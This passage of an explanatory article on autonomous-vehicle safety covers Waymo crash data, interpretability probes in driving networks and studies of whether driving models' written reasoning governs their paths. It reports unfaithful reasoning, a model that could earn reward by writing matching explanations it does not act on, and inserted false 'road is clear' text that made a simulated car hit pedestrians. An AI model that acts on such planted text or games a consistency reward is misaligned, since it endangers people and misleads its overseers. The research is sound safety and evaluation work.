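| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
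| Airbag deployed | 435 | 78 | 82% | 78 to 86% |
| Any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 82% | 79 to 84% |

The intervals in the last column are calculated from the crash counts, assuming that crashes are independent and the human rate is exact, so the real uncertainty is larger. Choosing a fair human rate is the harder problem, because robotaxis drive only on certain roads. Quartz (2026) notes that analysts have pointed to their use of pre-mapped urban roads as a limitation of the data.

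An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, with 1.28 per million miles against 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study compared about 50 million driverless miles in four areas from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by people in the same places and years, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). It counted all crashes serious enough to report to the police, so its 68 percent and Waymo's 95 percent measure different things.

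Austin was the only city where Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. The higher rate has no obvious connection with the school bus defect, since the study ended before the software release that Waymo blamed for it.

### How little a rare situation adds to an average

A car can have a low crash rate and still break one rule often, because that rule rarely matters and breaking it rarely causes a crash. The number of serious crashes that school buses add to the total is

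miles × buses met per mile × violations per bus × serious crashes per violation

Suppose a Waymo car meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, illegally passes one in every 100, and causes a serious injury in one of every 10,000 violations. All three rates are assumptions. Over 271 million miles, the fleet would meet 27,100 buses and commit 271 violations, which would add 0.027 serious crashes to the three in the table.

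Now suppose that the cars never stopped for a school bus. They would commit 27,100 violations and cause 2.7 more serious crashes on average. Waymo could still report 90 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, with a total of 5.7 compared with 58. The overall crash rate is therefore almost useless for checking whether the cars follow this rule, even though it is probably the best single measure of how much harm the fleet causes.

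The right measure is violations per stopped bus, and the fleet drives enough to estimate it. If a car passes none of n stopped buses illegally, its true violation rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, so it would have to encounter 3,000 stopped buses without a violation to show a rate below one in a thousand. At two million miles a week and one stopped bus every 10,000 miles, the fleet would meet that many in 15 school weeks. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each car had encountered.

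The same number would help to test Waymo's belief that its cars do better than people, but the comparison would also need the rate of violations per stopped bus in ordinary traffic. Human drivers don't set a high standard. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January had human drivers.

### Tesla, and the planned US rules

NHTSA opened a separate investigation in October 2025 into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, covering about 2.9 million cars. The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations with the software in use, including cars that ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes. Tesla required a driver to supervise the software, so these were violations that the driver did not prevent in time. NHTSA may never have received reports of violations that drivers prevented. The reports therefore can't be compared directly with those about Waymo's driverless cars, and they don't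 give a violation rate per red light.

In July 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, announced plans for federal requirements on how automated vehicles behave. The agency will ask the public and the industry which "behavioral competencies" these vehicles need, then develop tests to measure them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Morrison wants standards objective enough that a manufacturer can be certain whether its vehicle meets them. Officials aim to finish before President Trump's term ends.

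The school-bus incidents suggest how to test one competency well. The car should approach the bus from behind, from the opposite direction and from a side street where the bus's lights are hidden. The test has to continue until the bus leaves, because many of the cars stopped correctly at first. It should include remote staff who sometimes give the wrong answer. The manufacturer would have to repeat the test after every software release, since Waymo's defect appeared after an update to a different part of driving.

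## Reading the subproblems from inside the network

Repeating the school-bus test after every software release shows only how the system handles the approaches and bus positions in that test. Probes can show whether the network's activations encode whether a stop arm is out, and changing those activations can show whether the planned path depends on that information.

### How a linear probe works

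A linear probe multiplies each activation in a layer by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d + b

The z's are the activations, the w's are the probe's weights and b is a constant. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), which applies probes to a robot's control network, describes the procedure as extracting activations, building a data set from them and fitting this function. For the pedestrian at the crossing, an engineer would:

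1. Run the trained network on several thousand recorded scenes and save the activations of one layer.
2. Label each scene 1 if a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb and 0 if not.
3. Adjust the probe's weights, but not the network's, until the score is high for the first group and low for the second.
4. Measure how often the probe is right on scenes from other drives.

The probe is deliberately simple. A large network trained on the same activations might learn to locate the pedestrian itself, so its success would be little evidence that the driving network had already done so.

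Even a linear probe can do some of the calculation itself. For example, if a policy receives another car's position and speed, a probe could estimate the car's position one second later from those inputs alone, by adding the distance the car covers in a second to its current position. Researchers therefore train a second probe on the raw inputs and subtract its score from the activation probe's score. If the raw-input probe scores 30 and the activation probe scores 45, the 15-point difference measures how much easier the network has made the information to extract.

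For a network that takes camera images as input, a linear probe on the raw pixels is too easy a baseline to beat, because a linear function of pixels can recognise very little. A fairer baseline would be a probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights.

### What success and failure mean

A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but the path may not depend on it, as in the earlier braking formula, where the pedestrian had a weight of zero.

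In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) looked for such mismatches in Alpamayo 1, a VLA from NVIDIA. They used an image editor to remove objects one at a time from front-camera images of 210 street scenes, which gave 3,062 pairs of images. For each pair, they compared the planned paths and the language model's activations at the last token before a separate component generates the path.

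In about 17 percent of the removals, the activations at that token changed by more than the median amount, while the accuracy of the path changed by less than the median. In another 17 percent, the accuracy changed by more than the median and the activations by less, so the removed object seems to have affected the path without acting through that token. A probe on that token alone could miss such an object.

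Because the groups are defined by medians, these percentages don't show how often a large change occurs. The effects also varied between runs. Only about 40 percent of the three most influential objects in a scene stayed among the top three when the random seed changed.

A failed probe doesn't prove that information is absent, because the network may store it in a form that the probe can't read. Suppose two activations are each either 1 or −1, and a pedestrian is present exactly when they are equal. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, but the network's later layers could get all four right.

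Panda and colleagues found that removing a bus from the image moved the planned path by an average of 0.66 metres. Yet the logit lens, a tool that converts activations into probabilities for words, gave the word "bus" a slightly higher probability after the removal. The bus clearly affected the activations, but not in a form that this tool could detect.

### Forecasts of other vehicles

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used probes to study prediction in a policy trained by imitation, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and SMART, a network that forecasts the paths of many vehicles at once. SMART has no car of its own, so they picked one vehicle to play that part and treated its nearest neighbour as the other vehicle.

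The training data came from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second traffic recordings. For the two policies, the researchers excluded scenes with traffic lights or overpasses, which their simulator couldn't handle, leaving about 90,000. The policies received a map and the other vehicles' movements as numbers, with no camera images.

The researchers divided the 100 by 100 metre area around the car into an 8 × 8 grid and trained probes to predict which cell a vehicle would be in 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds later. They scored the probes by macro F1. For each cell, this combines the share of the probe's predictions that are correct with the share of vehicles it finds, then averages the results over the cells. The table shows how many percentage points the activations added to the score of the raw-input probe.

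| Training scenes | Imitation, 1 s ahead | Imitation, 4 s ahead | Reinforcement, 1 s ahead | Reinforcement, 4 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 5.6 | −0.8 |
| 80,000 | 6.1 | 1.6 | – | – |

The imitation policy's activations added information mainly about the next second, and the gain stopped growing after 10,000 scenes. SMART did about as well as this policy one second ahead, and its gain held at four seconds.

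The imitation policy's probe for other vehicles was poor in absolute terms, with a macro F1 score below 10 percent. A similar probe for the car's own future position scored above 50 percent. Macro F1 counts a rarely occupied cell as much as a busy one, which probably lowers the score for other vehicles, but the gap is still large. With more training data, the car's own position one second ahead became easier to decode from later layers than from early ones, while other vehicles' positions remained easier to decode from early layers. An engineer who probed only a late layer would therefore underestimate what the network had computed about traffic.

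The reinforcement-learning results show how hard it is to infer driving skill from a probe. As training scenes increased from 1,000 to 10,000, the share of runs in which this policy reached its goal rose from 87.5 to 98.9 percent, and vehicle collisions fell from 6.0 to 2.3 percent, but the probe's gain over the raw-input probe at four seconds disappeared. The policy may drive well without forecasts that far ahead. Or the raw-input probe may have improved, since Jeon and colleagues suggest that cars trained by self-play move more predictably, which would help that probe too.

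The grid also limits what the probes can detect. Each cell is 12.5 metres wide, enough for three lanes, so a vehicle in the car's own lane and one in the next lane are often in the same cell. Which of those two lanes a vehicle is in can matter more for coordination than any other difference.

### Empty roads and imminent collisions

Jeon and colleagues also removed other vehicles at random from 10,000 test scenes. When the self-driving car was alone, both policies left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though driving should get easier with less traffic. The effect was smaller for policies trained on more data.

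The researchers conclude that the policies depend partly on other vehicles in a spurious way. For example, a line of cars shows where the road goes, so a policy could learn the shortcut of keeping its lane by following traffic instead of the map. But the training data contains few empty roads, so a policy that uses traffic sensibly in ordinary scenes might still drive badly on an empty one. One could separate these explanations by removing only the vehicles that reveal the shape of the road.

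The probes were more informative about collisions. For each cell of the grid, the researchers compared the probability that the probe gave to a vehicle being there shortly before a collision with its average over whole drives. If w is the first number and a the second, the relative change is

(w − a) / a

A policy that anticipated the collision should show a strong increase in the signal near the car several seconds before it. In the imitation policy, the signal was weak and spread out until about the last second, when it concentrated close to the car. The reinforcement-learning policy showed a similar pattern, although it had too few collisions to fill much of the grid.

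Braking usually can't prevent a collision that is only one second away. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that starts braking 15 metres from a stationary obstacle, and slows at 6 metres per second squared, still hits it at 6.7 metres per second.

However, every case in this analysis ended in a collision, so it excludes any drives in which the signal rose early and the car avoided the other vehicle. The result shows that late recognition accompanies these crashes, but not that early recognition would have prevented them. Comparing the crashes with near misses would help.

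### Changing a forecast inside the network

To test whether the car's plan depends on these forecasts, Jeon and colleagues changed the forecasts directly. In an early layer, 128 numbers represent each vehicle. Call the list for one of the other vehicles g. The researchers replaced it with

g′ = g + (α / |S|) × Σₛ wₛ

where wₛ is the list of probe weights for a chosen cell s seconds ahead, |S| is the number of forecast times and α sets the strength of the change. With a single forecast time, the probe's score for that cell rises by α times the sum of the squared weights. The first probe is therefore bound to report a vehicle moving towards the chosen cell if α is large enough. What the experiment tests is the effect on the rest of the network, which a second probe measures by decoding the car's own planned position from a later layer.

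In one version, the researchers moved another vehicle's forecast into the car's path and checked whether the car's plan changed to avoid it. In the other, they replaced a wrong forecast with the correct one and checked whether the plan improved. The table shows how often the decoded plan changed as intended.

| Network | Conflict added | Wrong forecast corrected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
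| Reinforcement-learning policy | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

A little over 60 percent of the plans changed in each network. This is better evidence that forecasts affect plans than a successful probe would be, because the researchers changed only the numbers for the other vehicle.

The failures are harder to interpret. The decoded plan changed route in 20 of the 23 cases where the imitation policy should have changed its route, but it sped up in only 4 of the 15 cases where the policy should have sped up. The policy may not respond to a gap opening ahead. Alternatively, the second probe may miss the change, because a car that drives 2 metres per second faster gains only 8 metres in four seconds and may stay in the same cell.

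We also don't know how often the plan would change if the researchers pushed the activations in a random direction. In the few such cases they illustrate, the plan sometimes stayed the same and once became a zigzag. Without that rate, it isn't clear how much of the 60 percent depends on the content of the forecast.

The corrections matter most for safety, but the researchers tried only 34, of which 20 worked. They also read every change from a probe and didn't let the car drive the new plan. These results support a link between forecasts and plans inside the network, but they don't establish that correcting a forecast prevents a crash.

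### Finding features without labels

A probe finds only what someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder looks for recurring patterns in the activations without labels. It is a small network trained to rebuild a list of activations x from a few building blocks:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Each d is a fixed direction, which researchers call a feature, and each z is the strength of that feature in the current scene. Training reduces the difference between x and its reconstruction while allowing only a few z's to be above zero at once. A single activation often responds to several unrelated things, but under this limit each feature tends to stand for something that occurs on its own, such as a car directly ahead. Researchers name a feature by looking at the scenes in which it is strongest. They can then raise or lower its z, rebuild the activations and run the rest of the network.

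*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) does this with a planner that uses one front camera, proposes 50 paths and selects the one it scores best. The planner combines the image, the car's recent motion and the navigation command into 384 numbers, and the autoencoder represents them using at most 24 of its 384 features.

Features that tended to be active together formed four groups, which corresponded to slow driving straight ahead, fast driving straight ahead, left turns and right turns. The most active group matched the navigation command in 98.3 percent of scenes. The command is one of the planner's inputs, so the match shows mainly that the features preserved that input.

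A better test of scene understanding is how much the network's features depend on the image. The researchers ran 9,000 images through the network, pairing each with every combination of three commands and two recent motions. The image accounted for 14.3 percent of the variation in the features by itself and another 18.5 percent in combination with the other inputs. The remaining variation, about two thirds of the total, did not depend on the image.

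They then edited 615 images while keeping the command and recent motion the same. The edits included 193 traffic lights changed from green to red and 145 added pedestrians. In one example, a red light strongly changed a few features, and the planned path changed from driving on to stopping. Not every edit changed only its target; in one case, the image editor deleted parked cars while adding a stop sign.

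If a feature that responds to a red light also causes braking, strengthening it without changing the image should make the planner brake more. For the features that responded most to edits of this kind, the two effects matched in direction in 61 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent by chance. The correlation between the sizes of the effects was 0.172, so the response to the edit explained only about 3 percent of the variation in braking. The feature with the most reliable effect on braking belonged to the group for fast driving straight ahead, which suggests that the scenes in which a feature is strongest can be a poor guide to what it does.

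Finally, the researchers used the features to correct the planner's scores for its 50 paths, which reduced the average path error by 3.44 percent. Similar corrections reduced it by 2.74 percent using the original activations and by 2.86 percent using an encoder trained from scratch for the task. The average error was 1.40 metres, so the features reduced it by about 5 centimetres, of which the autoencoder accounts for about 1. All these tests were open-loop.

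### A possible traffic-light shortcut

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, used sparse autoencoders to look for faults. One of their planners, GTRS, gives every candidate path separate scores for collisions, progress, traffic lights and several other criteria. They replaced each feature's strength with its average value and measured how much each score changed.

Features that responded to a car ahead affected all the scores, including the one for obeying traffic lights. Cars often queue at red lights, so the planner may have learned to treat a car close in front as a sign of a red light. If so, it could run the light when it is first in line. Motzkus and Bernhard didn't test this with edited images. GTRS's traffic-light score on NAVSIM was already 99.9 out of 100, so the benchmark can't show how serious any such fault is. Testing the planner on images of red lights with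 and without a car in front would show this.

They also found that removing the rear camera's images from another planner, iPad, left its features unchanged. The planner apparently ignored that camera, which would be a serious flaw in a car that has to change lanes.

Switching off three features in GTRS that seemed to lower several scores raised the overall NAVSIM score from 49.6 to 59.3, and the score for staying on the road from 74.6 to 87.5. But the progress score fell from 63.8 to 53.8, so the planner became more cautious as well as more accurate.

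The original planner scored 52.4 without the autoencoder, so the gain over it is 6.9 points rather than 9.7. Even that may overstate the effect of switching off the three features. With a larger autoencoder and every feature left on, the planner scored 55.2, so imperfect reconstruction alone can raise the score by almost three points. The paper doesn't report results for switching off three random features, which would have been a useful comparison.

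### Preventing simulated crashes

Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, changed activations inside world models and measured the effect on the planned path itself. These models learn to predict how a scene will develop as well as how to drive. The researchers used features that were each made up of several related directions. They picked 16 crashes, eight from each of two models, and searched for a change to the activations that would prevent each one.

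They ran each change three times with different random noise. In 11 of the 16 cases, the car avoided an at-fault collision in all three runs. In six of those, it also passed every check on road position, direction, time to collision, comfort and progress. Each run tested a single four-second plan, and the other vehicles followed their recorded paths whatever the car did.

In one case, the car was about to hit a box truck. Adding a direction within a feature that responds to the backs of cars made the car slow down and avoid the truck. Three random directions within the same feature didn't prevent the collision, and restoring the original activations brought the collision back. These controls make the result more convincing than the successful change alone.

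Tao and colleagues suggest that information about the truck originally had too little influence on when the car slowed down. A simpler explanation could be that the direction they applied acts as a general signal to slow down. They had chosen it because it made the car slow down in another scene, and it still worked when they applied it outside the part of the image that contained the truck. The change was also more than ten times the size of the original activations, so it may have put the network in a state that never occurs in normal driving.

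### What a safety argument would need

A safety argument is a structured case that a system is safe enough within its operational design domain, with evidence for each step. An engineer contributing to one would have to start with a requirement, such as that the network's activations represent the pedestrian by the time the car is 40 metres from the crossing. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robots, chose its features in advance for this reason. Researchers can check a feature chosen in advance against known facts, but if they name a feature after finding it, the name depends on which scenes they happened to inspect.

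The probe's error rate then has to be measured on scenes that weren't used to train it. By the rule used earlier for school buses, the probe would have to find the pedestrian in all of 3,000 independent scenes to support a miss rate below one in a thousand. These scenes have to include dangerous ones, because Jeon and colleagues found the weakest signals several seconds before collisions, when the information would have been most useful.

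Evidence that the car uses the information must come from closed-loop driving. Removing the pedestrian from the activations should make the car drive on when nothing else requires it to stop, and adding one should make it stop. Random changes of the same size should have neither effect. All the changes need to stay within the range that real scenes produce. The engineer would also have to look for other routes from the image to the path, because information about the objects bypassed the token in Alpamayo 1.

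All of this applies to one version of the network. Retraining can change which features the network learns, as training on different roads did for ALVINN, so a probe fitted to the old version may fail on the new one. The engineer would have to refit the probe and repeat the tests for each release.

No study described here comes close to meeting these conditions. For now, the methods are more useful for deciding what to test on a track or in a simulator. For example, a tester can check for the possible shortcut in GTRS by putting the car first in line at a red light and seeing whether it stops.

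## Whether the reasons a model states determine what it does

A VLA may write "a pedestrian is waiting, so I am slowing down" before it plans a path, and an engineer can read this without a probe. The sentence explains the braking only if the path depends on the sentence and the sentence depends on the pedestrian. The first condition fails if the car is braking for the van ahead and would do so whatever the model wrote, and the second fails if the model writes the same sentence at every crossing, even when nobody is there.

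*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the path depends on the text by changing the text while keeping the images, and whether the text depends on the scene by changing the images.

### Changing the text

The study covered four VLAs. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then outputs the path as tokens in the same sequence. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 each write one sentence of reasoning, and a separate decoder generates the path from the language model's internal features. ORION answers several rounds of questions about the scene, but its planner receives a summary token instead of the words.

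The procedure for each scene was:

1. Let the model write its text and plan a path.
2. Change the text, keep all the other inputs, and let the model plan again.
3. Measure the average distance d between the two paths.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a paraphrase that keeps the original meaning, and subtract the result.

The effect of the change in meaning is then

Δ = d(edited text) − d(paraphrase)

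The subtraction matters because any change in wording can shift the path. If reversing the decision moves the path by 0.8 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.5, the change in meaning accounts for only 0.3 metres.

In three of the edits, the researchers changed the stated decision by having another language model rewrite it (for example, from "nudge left" to "nudge right"), negating it with a template, or replacing it with a decision from another scene. Two other edits removed the content, one by deleting the text and the other by filling its space with meaningless tokens. For comparison, the researchers also blanked the cameras and measured how far the path moved. The table gives average displacements in metres, with the effect of paraphrasing subtracted for the text edits.

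| Model and scenes | Deleted | Filler | From another scene | Rewritten | Negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, nuScenes | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, nuScenes | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA data | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA data | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
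| Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA data | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of ordinary text mattered more than its content. Rewriting ORION's decision moved the path slightly less than a paraphrase did. Alpamayo-R1 responded clearly to a rewritten decision but only weakly to the other two changes to the decision.

All three changed Alpamayo-1.5's path, by 14 to 19 percent as much as blanking the cameras did. But deleting the model's text moved the path hardly more than paraphrasing it did. This model apparently doesn't need a written reason to plan its usual path, but a misleading one can change the path.

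Manalu and colleagues conclude that the text has only a weak influence. Blanking the cameras is a harsh comparison, though, and the right size of response depends on the edit. Nudging left instead of right may move a path by only a metre or so, and 0.64 metres would then be a large part of the full response. Changing "keep your speed" to "stop" should have a much greater effect. At 10 metres per second, a car covers 64 metres in the 6.4 seconds that Alpamayo-1.5 plans ahead, but it stops within 17 metres if it brakes at 3 metres per second squared. The rewritten decisions moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by only 2.09 metres on average, so changes that large must have been rare. Separate results for steering and speed would show how much of the weak average comes from edits that called for only a small change.

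### Erasing the object

In the second test, the researchers erased the object that each model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, from the camera images, along with its shadows and reflections. The model then wrote new text and planned a new path. The researchers prepared edited images for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA. They did not run this test on ORION.

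All three models updated their text, and none still described the erased object as present. The paths changed too in some cases, but they did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had planned to nudge right around a truck. After the truck was erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed nearly the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often the path changed along with the text, so the models can't be ranked on this test.

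The result for the text is encouraging, but any model that describes its images fairly accurately would stop mentioning an erased truck. The evidence that the truck was the reason for the decision would be stronger if erasing objects that shouldn't matter, such as a parked car across the street, left the decision unchanged.

### Agreement without influence

Checking whether the path matches the text is no substitute for these edits. Manalu and colleagues compared the two in scenes where a model stated that it would move left or right. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 nuScenes scenes, although changing its stated decision had little effect. Alpamayo-1.5, whose path responded most to changes in meaning, matched its text in only 71 of 155 scenes, and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, both about the rate expected by chance.

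AutoVLA's high rate of agreement may come from a common cause. A navigation instruction to turn left, which AutoVLA receives as input, can produce both the word "left" and a path to the left. The two then agree even if neither affects the other. Similarly, a pedestrian can cause both the word "stop" and the braking.

Alpamayo's low rates may partly come from how the researchers measured direction. They used the sideways position of the path's endpoint, which also depends on bends in the road. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives an example in which Alpamayo-1.5 wrote "nudge left" but the path ends 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, because the road bends right. Relative to the lane, the car does move left, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. Some of the apparent contradictions may therefore be paths that match the text but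 follow a curved road.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) more directly compared how well a model's text matches its driving with how much the text influences it, using the CARLA simulator. ORION's text matched its planned change in speed in 74 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the situation. The researchers then took a text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. This shortened the planned path by an average of 0.44 metres over three seconds. The text affected the path, but not through its meaning, since the same words shuffled into nonsense shortened it by 0.43 metres and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 metres.

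Alpamayo-1.5 showed less agreement between its text and its driving, but its driving responded to the text's meaning. Text about a pedestrian or a car ahead shortened its path, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it. With the text about a car ahead, it travelled 20 metres less than usual in 5.9 seconds. Some of its mismatches were harmless, because the text still gave braking as the action after the car it was driving had slowed almost to a stop.

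A VLA that follows its text is easier to explain, but a mistake in the text can cause a crash. The researchers put an obstacle in the simulated road and inserted text stating that the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it always stopped for a car that blocked the lane. Without the inserted text, it had stopped for every obstacle.

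CARLA's images differ from the real ones Alpamayo-1.5 was trained on, which probably makes the model rely less on its cameras and more on its text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the sizes of these effects as upper limits. ORION was trained to drive in CARLA, so its results don't have this problem.

### Questions about causes

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, tested whether models can identify which objects matter in the first place. The benchmark uses 850 recorded nuScenes scenes and divides the visible objects into three groups:

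- **Active:** removing the object during the last two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. A green light is active if the car is going because of it.
- **Dormant:** the object has no effect now, but one plausible change within half a second could give it one. A pedestrian beside the crossing is dormant until they step out.
- **Distractor:** the object is visible but has no plausible way of affecting the car at the moment, like a van parked well off the road.

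The benchmark has 7,285 questions about these objects, most with yes-or-no answers. Some are about what would happen if a light turned red, and others are about whether the car would still have gone if the light had been red. Language models drafted the labels and questions. People reviewed every scene and corrected 46 percent of the descriptions. A later check of 365 questions found three wrong answers.

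The best of 13 models, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6 percent correctly, compared with 45.8 percent for random guessing. Four driving models did worse than guessing, including Alpamayo-1.5 at 36.9 percent. But answers in an unreadable format counted as wrong, and Chembu and colleagues attribute ORION's score of zero on the multiple-choice questions to its output format. The lowest scores therefore partly measure whether a driving model can still answer questions in the required format.

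Across the 13 models, the share of correct answers was only weakly correlated with the average path error (−0.1). With so few models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible. Even a correlation of zero would not show that any particular model's text has no effect on its path, because the models also differ in their path decoders and training data.

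The benchmark also has 1,000 reference paths for changed situations, such as a red light instead of a green one. The question describes the change, but the images still show the original scene. ORION planned essentially the same path as before in 98.7 percent of these cases, and SimLingo in 80.4 percent. WiseAD did best, changing its path appropriately in 48.7 percent. An unchanged path fails this test, but in a real car it may be better to rely on cameras that show a green light than on a sentence about a red one.

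Language models and a planning tool generated the reference paths, which no driver drove. Automatic checks removed 177 of 1,177 candidates because they collided or left the road. A car could brake early or late for a red light, and both could be safe, but the score measures the distance from just one synthesised path.

### Masking the inputs

Chembu and colleagues also tested directly whether the text determines the path. They used a scene where the car accelerates straight through a green light, and hid the camera images, the car's past movement and the model's reasoning in every combination. When they didn't hide the reasoning, they replaced it with each of five texts in turn, one each for caution, an emergency stop, fast acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. If the path depends on the text, these should produce clearly different paths.

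For the two driving models, Alpamayo-1.5 and OpenREAD, all five paths were nearly the same whenever the model had camera images. Without images, OpenREAD's paths differed, and more so when the researchers also hid the car's past movement. Alpamayo-1.5's paths stayed close to one another in every combination of inputs. The two general-purpose models in the test mostly produced unusable paths once the researchers hid the images or the reasoning.

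Testing four models on one scene can show that text sometimes has no influence, but not how often. The result for Alpamayo-1.5 also conflicts with the other two studies, in which changing the model's text changed its path. A clear view of a green light may outweigh the text, as a car blocking the lane did in CARLA, but that would not explain why the text still had no effect without images. The inserted text may never have reached the part of the network that generates the path. Repeating the procedure on scenes where Manalu and colleagues found a large effect would test this.

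### How text can help without controlling the path

Training a model to write the text can make it drive better, even if the path does not depend on the text. To write "a pedestrian is waiting", the network has to compute features that represent the pedestrian, and the path decoder can use those features directly. PARA-Drive's mapping and motion modules helped its planner in the same way.

The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* describes written reasoning as a scaffold for training. Some models learn from full explanations and later drive with short texts or none. OneVL, for example, replaces the written explanation with six internal tokens. It scored 88.84 on NAVSIM and took 4.46 seconds, while a version that wrote out its reasoning scored 88.29 and took 6.58 seconds. These scores can't show whether either version understood the scene better, since a planner can do well on NAVSIM even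 with old images.

Not every experiment finds that written reasoning improves planning. As Manalu and colleagues describe it, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) trained driving models with and without various kinds of information. Planning stayed strong without written reasoning and even without images, but got worse without the background information supplied as text. The study proposed that the reasoning is a by-product of planning rather than a cause of it. Comparing separately trained models can show whether training on explanations helps, but not whether a finished model uses the explanation it has just written.

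*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. The paper uses 200 scenes to compare Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning. After training, the models' planned paths often improved even when their written reasoning had stayed the same or become worse.

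### Training models to follow their reasons

Foutter and colleagues therefore added a reward for consistent reasoning. Their model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a short decision before it plans a path. A second network, Pinocchio, estimates the probability that each step fits an earlier one. It checks the description against the image, the justification against the description, the decision against the justification, and the path against both the decision and the justification. Leaving aside a small reward for correct formatting, the model's reward is

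R = −(average path error) + Σ log cᵢ

where cᵢ is Pinocchio's probability for check i. The logarithm is near zero when Pinocchio is confident that two steps fit and strongly negative when it is confident that they don't.

The table shows results for about 20,000 scenes in Germany, after training on US data. A response counts as consistent only if it passes all five checks.

| Training | Consistent responses (%) | Average path error (m) |
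|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.7 | 6.12 |
| Reward for accurate paths | 43.4 | 4.17 |
| Reward for reasoning like the expert's | 57.5 | 4.28 |
| Reward from Pinocchio | 61.4 | 4.32 |

Compared with the reward for accurate paths, Pinocchio raised consistency by 18 percentage points but increased path error by about 4 percent. Google's Gemini produced the labels Pinocchio learned from and also evaluated the results, so part of the gain may reflect Gemini's particular standards. Its labels did mostly agree with those of human annotators.

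The researchers also had Gemini add hazards, such as a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio gave the right reason and a matching path in 7.6 percent of them (about five scenes), compared with 4.6 percent (about three) for Alpamayo-1.5. With so few successes, the reported 1.6-fold improvement is weak evidence that the training helps.

A consistent response can still have the common-cause problem. Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful model would pass every check if the checks were perfect, but they point out that passing every check doesn't make a model faithful. A model could compute its path directly from the images, write a matching explanation beside it, and receive just as high a reward.

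*Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) addresses this by changing the training examples. Ordinary recordings contain only one path per scene, so the paper adds alternatives by changing the speed along the expert's path. The same images might come with three paths, one each for "stop", "slow down" and "keep your speed". The planner can't fit all three from the images alone, so it has to use the decision. Alternatives that would cause a collision or break certain traffic rules are excluded.

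On Bench2Drive, Commit2Drive's planned path contradicted its stated decision in 1.8 percent of cases. MindDrive, an earlier vision-language-action model, contradicted its own decision in the vast majority of frames. Commit2Drive had a driving score of 78.50 and a success rate of 55.91 percent. Its driving score is lower than SimLingo's, but it uses a small language model with half a billion parameters.

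The planner receives a code for the decision, such as stopping within a certain distance, but not the reason for it. *Commit2Drive* therefore strengthens the link between the decision to stop and the braking, but it doesn't show that the model decided to stop because of the pedestrian. The link is learned, and nothing forces the final path to follow the decision while the car is driving.

### Checking the text while the car drives

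A separate program can compare each path with its text and raise an alarm if they don't match. Yu and colleagues tested such monitors on 150 pairs of texts and paths that Alpamayo-1.5 produced in reconstructed street scenes. They first judged whether each text reliably described what the car should do. Fifty did not, mostly because they described something the images didn't support. Of the texts about following another vehicle, 40 of 52 were reliable, compared with only 16 of 42 about changing lanes.

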